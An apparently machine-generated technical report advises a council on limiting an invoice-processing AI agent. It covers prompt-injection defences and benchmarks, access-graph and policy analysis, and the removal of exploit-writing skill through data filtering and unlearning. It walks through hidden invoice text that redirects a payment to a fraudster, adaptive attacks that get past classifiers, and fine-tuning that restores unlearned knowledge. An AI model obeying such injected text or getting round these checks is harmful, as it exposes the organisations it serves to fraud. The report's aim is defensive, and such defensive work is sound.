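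For general assistants, a language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Once the agent finds out that the user's Slack name is "alice", for example, the model might restrict Slack messages to that name. A solver, a program that settles questions in formal logic, compares the new policy P′ with the old policy P. The change takes effect automatically only if

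A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows. Any other change would permit something new and needs approval. The council could have the gateway reject all such changes or send them to a person. In tests by Shi and colleagues, only 6% of changes needed approval. Progent does not stop an attacker who can achieve a goal using only permitted calls, for instance by persuading a shopping agent to prefer one valid product over another.

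ToolFence records more about each permission. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, have a language model convert the user's request into a list of permissions before the agent reads anything from outside. Each permission names a tool, its effect, the stage of the work at which the agent may use it, and the number of uses. It also states where each argument must come from. A sensitive value may have to appear in the user's request or in a trusted record, or the agent may have to take it from a particular field that a named tool returned. The agent can choose harmless values freely. Ordinary software then allows a call only if

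stage correct ∧ tool and effect correct ∧ arguments from permitted sources ∧ uses left > 0

If no permission covers a call, ToolFence can ask a separate language model whether the task requires the call and add a permission if the answer is yes. This helps when the original list omitted a legitimate step, but it also lets a model widen the agent's access.

### One invoice through the gateway

The council's own drafting operation takes only an amount, which leaves little for an attacker to redirect. Suppose the council had instead bought a connector whose drafting operation also takes a bank account. The council runs ToolFence as its gateway and writes the permissions itself, because the task is the same for every invoice.

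1. Before the agent opens the invoice, the gateway sets its permissions. The agent may draft one payment. The account must match the supplier record, and the amount must match the unpaid balance on the order.
2. The agent fetches an invoice for an order with £3,000 left to pay. Hidden text states that the supplier has changed banks, and tells the agent to pay a new account and release the money today. The gateway records the text as data, which cannot create a permission.
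3. The agent looks up the order and the supplier, as its permissions allow.
4. The model follows the hidden text and proposes a £3,000 draft to the new account. The tool, stage, amount and number of uses are all correct, but the account does not match the supplier record. The gateway blocks the call and returns an error.
5. The model proposes releasing a payment. No permission covers this, and the council has turned off the option of asking another model, so the gateway blocks it. The finance system would have rejected it anyway.
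6. The agent drafts £3,000 to the recorded account. This uses up its one permission to draft, and the finance officer receives an ordinary payment to approve.

The hidden text misled the model throughout, but no money was at risk. It could still have caused minor problems that the rules allowed, such as making the agent flag a valid invoice as faulty.

The result depends on where the council chose to get the account number. If the rule had taken it from the invoice, the gateway would have accepted the fraudster's account, because that was the account on the invoice. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested ToolFence's rules on 285 unauthorised calls. The full set of rules let five through, all from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's.

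### Results on AgentDojo

Most researchers test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel service. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and about 35 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. The benchmark hides instructions for one goal in data the agent will read during a task. It then checks the simulated accounts and messages to see whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives about 950 cases.

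The table compares agents without and with each defence. The completion figures come from tasks with no attack.

| Defence | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 43.1% | Li and colleagues |
| ToolFence | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | Li and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | 59.8% → 37.1% | Li and colleagues |
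| ToolFence | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% → 0% | 59.8% → 57.5% | Li and colleagues |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change | Shi and colleagues |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 152 attacks → 0 | 82% → 52% | Costa and colleagues |

FIDES's completion figures are averages over the four environments, weighted by number of tasks, and its attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark misjudged. The research teams used different models and attacks, so only results from the same team are directly comparable. Li and colleagues also had a stake in ToolFence doing well. They measured ToolFence's running time at 1.63 times that of an undefended agent, compared with nearly 13 times for CaMeL.

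A careful design should block some of the lost tasks. FIDES completed only about half of the banking tasks, partly because many of them ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. Better models also complete more tasks under the restrictions. In the travel environment, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Progent's 1.0% came from a deliberately unfavourable setting in which the gateway accepted every proposed expansion of the rules. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

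Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models, using a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of cases against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. With CaMeL on each agent, none succeeded against either model. A few still worked against the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro until the researchers also separated instructions from data between agents. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered task completion by an average of 13.4 percentage points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, compared with 21.6 points across all five models tested.

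GPT-5.5's perfect score without a defence is due more to the benchmark than to the model's resistance to attack, because AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed and widely known. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that none of the original AgentDojo cases it selected succeeded against a recent model, with or without a defence. When the researchers generated new cases, 17.5% succeeded against the undefended agent and 2.5% against CaMeL, which completed only 27.5% of the tasks.

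Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, used a language model to rewrite each attack based on how often it had worked. They tested ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, though on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. Against Progent, the rewritten attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model.

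Ma and colleagues also used a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, such as doing whatever a colleague has asked for by email. Agents using Progent completed fewer than 7% of these tasks, while undefended agents completed 37% to 47%. The council's agent has one repetitive job, so its completion rate should fall far less, but the council would have to measure this on its own invoices.

### Fixed rules and AI classifiers

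Many products use a different kind of gate, an AI classifier that judges incoming text or proposed actions. Such a gate can make attacks much less common, but it does not make the agent unable to do anything. If a classifier stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 63% for 100 attempts. Real attackers can do better by learning from their failures. Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them, on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a 2026 model. It stopped all the standard attacks, but after rewriting, 8.2% succeeded overall and 13.2% in the banking environment. PIGuard also removed so much harmless text that the agent completed 54.4% of ordinary tasks instead of 89.5%.

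Fraudulent invoices are particularly hard for classifiers to detect because they need not contain anything that looks like an instruction to an AI. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, a forged bill stated that the payee's account had changed. PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid the attacker. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 attacks that used false data in this way. The classifier Llama Prompt Guard 2 detected none of them, while CaMeL's strictest setting blocked them all. According to the paper, however, writing complete policies for CaMeL is much harder in real use than on a benchmark.

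Some classifiers interfere less with ordinary work. In *The Devil is in the Context*, PromptArmor, a filter that uses a general-purpose language model, reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 7.5%. The agent completed 90% of its tasks, more than three times as many as with CaMeL. PromptArmor may be the better choice for an assistant that summarises news articles, but it does not meet requirement A, which tolerates no successful release.

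Fixed rules can also fail if they are wrong or too broad, but an engineer can read a faulty rule, correct it and know that the correction will apply to every later call. Letting a model change fixed rules can weaken them. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, 29.4% of attacks succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3% with no defence. Li and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the reviewing model, which can grant overly broad permissions when an attacker makes a harmful action look like a necessary part of the task.

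The council should therefore ask the supplier, for each gate, whether any model's output can change a decision from "block" to "allow". If it can, the gate does not count towards requirements A to D. A classifier can still be useful before the fixed rules, to send suspicious invoices to staff. If it misses one, the rules still apply, and a false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time.

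## Checking that access is absent

The council has removed 34 of the agent's operations and put the rest behind a gateway, but an engineer still has to check that these limits are in place on the system its staff use. The engineer lists everything the running system can use, searches the list for a route to each forbidden effect, attempts the forbidden acts directly, without going through the model, and checks the receiving system to see what happened. The contract's test and audit terms provide the configuration exports and credentials needed for these checks.

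### Listing what the running system can use

The engineer should build the list from the live system, because the supplier's documents describe only the intended one. The list starts with every account that the agent or its supporting programs can act as. For the invoice agent, these include its accounts in the finance system and the mailbox, the account that runs its virtual machine, and the gateway's account. Exporting all accounts and roles from each system is safer than asking the supplier which ones the agent uses.

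Next, the engineer searches the virtual machine, the settings files and the gateway's store for credentials (keys, tokens and saved logins) and records the rights each one carries. An installer may have left an administrator's key behind. The engineer also requests the list of tools from each tool server and compares that list with the operations the underlying service accepts.

Connections are the easiest part to get wrong. Network records should cover at least one month-end, since some jobs run only then. The list of connections should also include every program that reads what the agent writes, such as scheduled imports, mail-forwarding rules and reports. These programs often belong to other teams and may not appear in the agent's documentation.

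The council's list should include access rights that nobody has used. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a tool that looks for outsiders' access to a customer's data. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the tool reports access that the rules allow, whether or not anyone has used it.

### Searching for a route

The engineer turns the list into a graph. Its points are accounts, programs, data stores and people, and its arrows show what each can read, write or trigger. Surapani and colleagues recommend distinguishing who holds authority from where information can flow. A mailbox involves both, because the agent has permission to read it and outsiders can put text in it. The points should also be fairly small. If the whole finance system is one point, every route leads to it, so supplier bank details and draft payments should be separate points.

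The search starts from the agent and repeatedly adds whatever the points found so far can affect:

R₀ = {agent}

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {y : some x in Rₙ can write to y, trigger y, or supply data that y reads}

On a finite graph, the search stops when a round adds nothing new to the set. If the forbidden effect is not in the final set, the graph contains no route to it. If it is in the set, someone has to investigate, because a program may read data without acting on it. For requirement A, the search finds the intended route, in which a finance officer reads a draft and approves it. The engineer removes that approval from the graph and searches again for other routes.

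Suppose staff ask for a running list of flagged invoices, and the supplier gives the agent a seventh tool, which edits a shared spreadsheet. The agent still has no right to edit supplier records, so requirement B appears to hold. The search finds this route:

1. The agent can edit every sheet in the file, including one where staff note changes to suppliers' details.
2. At 2 a.m., an import job reads that sheet.
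3. The job's account has the right to edit supplier records, and the job copies any new bank account number into the supplier database.

Text hidden in an invoice could lead the agent to enter a fraudster's account number in the sheet. The next day, the drafting operation would take the payee's account from the supplier record, as designed, and the finance officer would approve the draft because it matched the record. The money would go to the fraudster even though every control had worked correctly, and no log would show a refused request.

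The council could give the agent a separate file, but anyone else who can edit the shared one could still redirect payments. Removing the import job's permission to change bank details would stop anyone from redirecting payments this way. Staff would then enter those changes in the finance system by hand, which is probably little extra work because they happen only a few times a month. The engineer should repeat the search after the fix, in case the job now emails the rows it couldn't import to a clerk who types them in.

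### Sending the forbidden requests from a script

The graph may be missing an arrow, so the engineer also runs negative tests, which attempt a forbidden action and pass if the attempt fails. A script, rather than the model, sends the requests with the agent's credentials.

The script first sends a permitted request, such as looking up an order. If that fails, a later refusal may only mean that the token has expired. Each forbidden request should be valid in every other way, because the finance system might reject a made-up draft number without checking the account's rights. Using a test supplier, a bank account that the council owns and a draft for one penny limits the harm if a forbidden request succeeds.

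| Request | Requirement | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Release the one-penny draft | A | The finance system logs a refusal for lack of rights, and the bank receives nothing |
| Change the test supplier's account number | B | The finance system logs a refusal, and the number stays the same |
| Enter a new account number for the test supplier in the spreadsheet | B | The supplier record is the same after the nightly import |
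| Send a file to an outside server that the council controls | C | The firewall logs a block, and the server receives nothing |
| Give the agent's account the finance officer's role | D | The finance system logs a refusal, and the list of roles stays the same |

The spreadsheet test checks the supplier record the next morning because the spreadsheet itself is supposed to accept the edit. A script that checked only for refusals would miss this route.

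The full script should attempt all 34 removed operations through every interface the finance system offers, including file uploads and older, rarely used interfaces. One attempt per combination of operation and interface is usually enough because fixed rules give the same result each time, whereas a test of a model's behaviour needs many attempts.

The engineer should send test requests to the finance system both through the gateway and directly. The direct request should be sent from the gateway's machine, using the credential stored there. The gateway and the finance system make separate checks, so testing one does not show whether the other works.

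### Confirming each refusal

A "denied" message or log entry at the gateway does not prove that anything stopped the request. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting on AWS's agent gateway that lets customers test rules on real traffic. The gateway evaluates every request and records its decision but does not enforce it. Its records could therefore show a denial for a payment that the finance system released. A customer can apply the setting to one rule or to the whole gateway, and the gateway-wide setting overrides rules that are individually marked as active.

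The engineer should put a unique reference in each request and look for it in the logs of the system that would have carried out the action. The test passes if the log shows that the system refused the request for lack of rights. If there is no entry, something earlier, such as the firewall, stopped the request, and the finance system's own check remains untested. The engineer should also check the supplier record, the list of roles and the bank statement directly, since a log can be incomplete.

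### Whether the agent could ever gain a right

Tests cover the rights the agent has on the day they are run. The council also wants to know whether some series of permitted changes could later give the agent the right to release payments. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed how hard this question can be to answer. It represented a permission system as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might act on, and rights in the cells. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights or by creating or destroying rows and columns. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another user the right to read it. A right "leaks" if a command puts it in a cell that did not contain it.

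Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system and every starting table, whether a given right can leak. Their proof uses the commands to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. Each row stands for one cell of the machine's memory, and rights in the table record the symbol in that cell and the machine's current state. The commands leak a particular right exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always detect leaks could therefore determine whether any given program will finish, which is known to be impossible.

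The council's question is narrower, since it concerns one account, one right and one set of payments. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors in the 1976 paper and proved that this narrower question is also undecidable in general.

Neither result rules out a proof about a particular system. Tripunitara and Li describe a small system with six commands. Only one of them can give anyone the right to read a file, and the user giving that right must already have it. Since nobody has it at the start, nobody can ever get it, however many users and files the other commands create.

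Algorithms also exist for whole classes of system. Harrison and colleagues found one for systems in which each command makes a single change, though they thought such systems unrealistic. The question is also decidable if no command can create new users or objects, but the calculation may take impractically long. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in the same year for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

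The council can make its own case manageable by freezing the list of accounts, roles and resources for the life of the baseline. The engineer can then ignore every rule that removes a right and apply the rules that add rights until no new ones appear. With 60 accounts, 200 resources and 10 kinds of right, this ends after at most 120,000 additions. The method catches every leak as long as no rule depends on someone lacking a right, but it may raise false alarms because it can combine rights that would never exist at the same time.

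Administrators can give the release right to anyone, so the answer is always yes while they are in the table. Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted parties before running the check. The council can exclude its two administrators acting together, because requirement A already accepts the risk that they collude. It should leave programs in the table, because a program that works as instructed can still be part of a route to access, as the import job was for the supplier database.

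### What a policy analyser proves

A policy analyser is a program that works out which requests a set of access rules allows. Suppose the council's gateway uses Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for writing such rules. Each rule permits or forbids an action by some account on some resource, possibly under conditions. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any that permit it.

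The analyser translates the rules into a logical formula and asks a solver to look for a request that the rules allow and the requirement prohibits. As *AutoCedar* (2026) points out, many requirements can themselves be written as Cedar rules, which makes the comparison straightforward. The council wants to show that

allowed(rules) ∩ prohibited(requirement) = ∅

If the solver finds a request in both sets, it returns that request as a counterexample. If it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, no such request exists. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that describes the language and its analyser, reports that comparing two versions of the rules for a code-sharing service took about 61 milliseconds.

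The proof covers every request that fits the schema, the file that lists the kinds of account, action and resource. It also covers every valid arrangement of users and groups, including ones that don't exist yet. If members of an approvers group may release payments, and the schema lets the agent's account join groups, the solver will return a counterexample in which the agent is an approver. The council can then add a rule that forbids the agent's account from releasing payments. The proof then succeeds, and it stays true whatever groups an administrator later puts the agent in. The rule should have no further conditions. Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error during evaluation, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), so a faulty condition could disable the prohibition.

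The proof takes several things for granted:

- **The schema is complete and accurate.** *Cedar* gives an example in which two sets of rules are equivalent until someone adds a new action to the schema under an existing one. If an update gives the council's connector a "release batch" action, a rule that forbids only "release payment" does not cover it. The analyser also has no way to detect that an operation called "draft payment" sends money.
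- **The gateway enforces the rules that the engineer analysed.** A gateway that only logs its decisions would make the proof irrelevant.
- **Every request goes through the gateway.** AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* states that enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway.
- **The account in the request is the right one.** If the agent obtains a finance officer's token, its requests count as the officer's.
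- **The software is correct.** Cedar's developers proved its main properties with the proof checker Lean, including that a prohibition always wins. They also compared the working code with the proved version on random inputs, which exposed nearly two dozen bugs.

An analyser can also catch mistakes that a person reading the rules would miss. AWS describes a shop whose agent may discount orders of 50 items or more, except for limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The longer rule looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, and the analyser reports the new rule as more permissive.

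AWS has a similar analyser for the access rules of its cloud services. A customer lists actions or resources, and the tool checks that a policy does not allow access to them. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* explains that when the tool cannot settle a case, it fails the policy, so a failure may be a false alarm. AWS describes a pass as giving "a high degree of assurance". The check uses only the policies it receives, so it cannot determine, for example, whether an account belongs to a particular organisation.

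### Permissions spread across several agents

These analysers check one request at a time, and every request in the spreadsheet route was allowed. The same is true of routes that run through several agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, by Christophe Parisel, proposes a way to search for such routes. It links one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Message links run in both directions, because a reply can carry injected instructions back to the agent that assigned the work. An agent's effective reach is then its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

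The method looks for three harmful combinations. In the first, an agent can approve another agent's access and also influence what that agent does with it. In the second, an agent can influence the one that approves its own access, for example by leaving it a note. In the third, linked agents can together reach two areas that the organisation wants to keep apart. The search takes little computation. For n agents with up to m actions each, it compares at most n(n − 1)m² pairs of actions, which is 36,000 for ten agents with 20 actions each.

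The method keeps only the links that score above a threshold, and this could cause the council to miss the route it most needs to find. The score is the largest distance between the actions of the two agents that the link involves:

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F runs from 1 to 2 as the resources become more sensitive, so resources in distant departments score high. If finance is two levels below the top of the council's chart, two agents that work only within finance can score at most 2 × 2⁻⁵, or about 0.06. In Parisel's invented company, the threshold is about 0.22, chosen to catch links between finance and engineering. A real link from a deciding agent back to a requesting agent, both using the same finance controls unit, scores only 0.014, so the analysis excludes it. Parisel leaves such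 local links to ordinary access controls. The council should set the threshold to zero and keep every link, because its main danger is inside one department.

A match shows that permissions could combine, not that data actually flows that way, so someone has to follow up each one.

A single agent can also accumulate too much information through permitted actions. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the literature they reviewed that limits the total information an agent gathers relative to what its task needs. If the invoice agent kept notes between invoices, it could assemble a list of what the council owes every supplier from legitimate lookups alone. The council would be more likely to meet Requirement C if it cleared the agent's memory after each invoice. A tester can check this by looking for one invoice's details in storage after the agent has started the next.

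### Errors that make access look absent

A supplier may offer a demonstration copy for testing, with sample data, new accounts and no nightly import. The spreadsheet test would pass there because nothing reads the spreadsheet. The gateway might also enforce its rules on the copy but only log decisions on the live system. Before accepting any result, the council should compare the exported roles, connections and settings of both systems. It should then repeat the least risky tests, such as releasing the one-penny draft, on the live system. The council also needs proof that the version it tested is still running.

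Inherited roles are another common cause of false passes. The agent's account may have no release right of its own but belong to a "finance systems" group that someone once added to the approvers group. An analyser that examines only the account's own policy will miss this. A pass from AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted* means only that the specified policy does not allow the listed permissions, and another policy still might. A separate AWS analysis combines all the policies affecting a user or role and reports its effective permissions. AWS says this analysis covers only the resources that the customer selects, so the council would have to include every one that can affect a payment or a supplier record. Agents can also inherit rights from each other. Surapani and colleagues note that on Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, an agent calls a second agent under the permissions of its role, with no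 narrower grant for the task.

Testers can also mistake the model's behaviour for a limit on its access. They cannot infer the account's rights from a refusal, or from a reply that the agent has no such tool. AWS's gateway leaves out of the model's list any tool that its rules would always deny, so the model never tries to use it. AWS presents this as an extra layer of protection, and the gateway still checks each call that arrives. If a supplier hid the release tool but left the account's right in place, the conversation with the agent would look the same as if the right had been removed. Testers would discover the remaining right only through the script's direct request to the finance system.

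## Removing an ability from the model itself

To meet requirement E, a developer has to supply a model that cannot write working software exploits. The developer can leave the relevant material out of training, confine what the model learns from that material to certain weights and then delete them, or alter the model after training. These methods have worked fairly well in small models on specialised subjects such as virology and medicine. Exploit writing is harder to remove because it draws heavily on ordinary programming.

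In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. After each batch of text, the training software calculates the loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the actual next tokens. It also calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Fine-tuning repeats this process on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

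### The WMDP test

Researchers who remove dangerous knowledge from a model need a way to measure it without publishing it. Many use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions with four answers each. The questions cover subjects close to weapons work, including biology and cybersecurity, but the answers are fairly harmless in themselves. For example, one biology question is about which mutations appeared when a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals.

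A model can score above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions. They therefore dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so that it could not compare the options.

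WMDP's cybersecurity questions are only a rough guide to requirement E. They test knowledge of attacks, but writing a working exploit also takes programming, debugging and many failed attempts. A model could score badly on the questions and still work out an exploit from source code it was given.

### Leaving documents out

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model stays ignorant of a subject if it never reads about it. They designed a filter with two steps:

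1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on worrying areas of biology. Simple software then searches every training document for these terms. More than 90% of documents contain too few of them to need a closer look.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and separates the worrying ones from ordinary biology.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. For the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had caught, about 8% of the total, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing harmful text.

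The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. When they scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as chance on the biology questions. The filtered models showed no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those earlier safeguards.

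O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect an attacker to find collecting good training material harder than running the training, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. That obstacle is probably smaller for exploits, because security researchers publish many working examples.

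Training on false information did not work better than filtering alone. When O'Brien and colleagues added documents that a language model had rewritten to contain incorrect biology, the filtered models' scores often rose. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Leaving out single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one paragraph is a problem. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from occasional phrases in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens from the training data. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

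Rathi and Radford first needed a label for every token. They used an existing tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning, and picked out 600 that concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of being medical, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Running this tool on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a small classifier.

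The researchers tried two ways of using the labels. In the first, the model read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the second, a blank marker replaced each medical token, so the model never saw the original. The second method removed more of the model's medical ability.

With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. Token filtering also became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one, when answering in its own words, described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Biology scores fell slightly, and other subjects were unaffected.

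An attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model instead of repeating its pretraining, so the factor of 7,000 doesn't measure how hard the removal is to undo. Rathi and Radford measured this separately by training each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. Undoing token removal took 13 times as much of this training as undoing RMU, a leading method for altering a finished model. For every method, however, larger models needed less of this training relative to their pretraining.

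A model that lacks a subject may answer questions about it with confident nonsense. Rathi and Radford trained the token-filtered model to decline medical questions, and it did so twice as often as the unfiltered model given the same training. It probably only had to detect that the text was unfamiliar. The document-filtered model learned this badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

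### Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

Anthropic has tried milder measures on much larger models. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber skills during training, according to Bathgate's *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*. For the next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, it "intentionally avoided" training on cyber tasks, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Avoiding such training is a much weaker step than filtering, because a model that never practises attacks can still learn about them from the code, bug reports and articles in its training text.

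Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the model's test results with those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, a stronger model that is not on general release. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Targets in that test that the model fully exploited | 0 | 4 | 13 |
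| Working exploits in 250 attempts on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Full exploits of the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at turning them into exploits. Anthropic's training policy may explain this gap, but the two models may also differ in many other ways. To isolate the effect of the policy, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 5 with a version that had the same training plus cyber tasks.

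The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less encouraging for a buyer. Anthropic avoided cyber tasks for both models, but full exploits of Chrome's engine rose from 2 with Opus 4.8 to 99 with the model released two months later. Anthropic attributes the rise to general improvements. Opus 4.8 was already somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests without safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8.

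The UK AI Security Institute also found almost no gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in attacks on simulated networks. An early version of Opus 5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker has less need to write a difficult exploit. A model could therefore be fairly weak at the skill named in requirement E and still break into a badly defended council network.

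The gap in exploit writing did not last long either. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests, but Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matched or outperformed Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its *System Card* (2026).

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Filtering depends on good labels, because the model can learn from any harmful passage that the filter misses. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to tolerate some mistakes. Before pretraining, the developer reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject. When the software processes text with that subject's label, it lets only the reserved weights change:

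change in reserved weights = −η · gradient

change in all other weights = 0

Here η is the training step size. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should remove most of what the model learned from the labelled text. Shilov and colleagues proposed a later version of the idea, selective gradient masking, in 2025.

The method tolerates labelling mistakes because, once the reserved weights contain most of the model's knowledge of a subject, an unlabelled passage on that subject will tend to use them too. Much of what the model learns from the passage should then end up in the weights that the developer deletes. Rathi and Radford point out that this relies on the model itself to identify what belongs to the subject, whereas filtering relies on a separate classifier.

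The developer must choose which subject to make removable before pretraining, and training the weights that are later deleted uses computing that could have improved the rest of the model. But one training run can produce two models. A developer could offer the complete model to vetted security firms and the reduced one to a council.

### Unlearning in a finished model

Most suppliers start with a model that someone else has already trained. Unlearning methods alter such a model using a forget set, which contains examples of the unwanted material, and a retain set, which contains examples of what the model should still be able to do. The simplest method reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability that the model assigns to the forget set. That probability can keep shrinking towards zero indefinitely, so the method has no natural stopping point and can damage the model's other abilities.

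Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces the pressure as the text becomes less likely. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give its loss as

L = −(2/β) · mean of log σ(−β log r(x)), with r(x) = π_θ(x) / π_ref(x)

Here x is a text in the forget set, π_θ(x) is the probability that the current model gives it, and π_ref(x) is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the training signal weakens as the text becomes less likely. If β is 1, the loss for one text simplifies to 2 log(1 + r), where r is π_θ(x)/π_ref(x). At the start r is 1 and the loss is about 1.39. Once the text is a hundred times less likely than before, the loss is about 0.02 and can hardly fall further, so training on that text changes the model very little. Developers usually add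 a second term that rewards good performance on the retain set.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disrupts the model's internal processing instead of its final output. Inside the network, a long list of numbers represents each token in its context. RMU picks a random direction and trains the model to move these numbers towards it whenever the text belongs to the forget set:

L = mean over x of Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

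The sum covers every token t in a text x, where h(t) is the token's internal representation, u is the random direction, and c sets how far along u the representation should go. Another term keeps the representations of the retain set close to their original values. Later layers then receive something close to noise when the text concerns the forbidden subject, but can process other text normally.

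Xiao and colleagues tested RMU and several other methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, using WMDP's cybersecurity material. They split the forget set into 80% and 20% parts that shared as little information as possible, and unlearned both. They then fine-tuned the model on the larger part and tested it on the smaller one. If its score rose, the knowledge had probably remained in the weights, since the fine-tuning had not taught it those answers.

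| Method | General knowledge | Cyber questions after unlearning | Cyber questions after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with minor components | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and minor components | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

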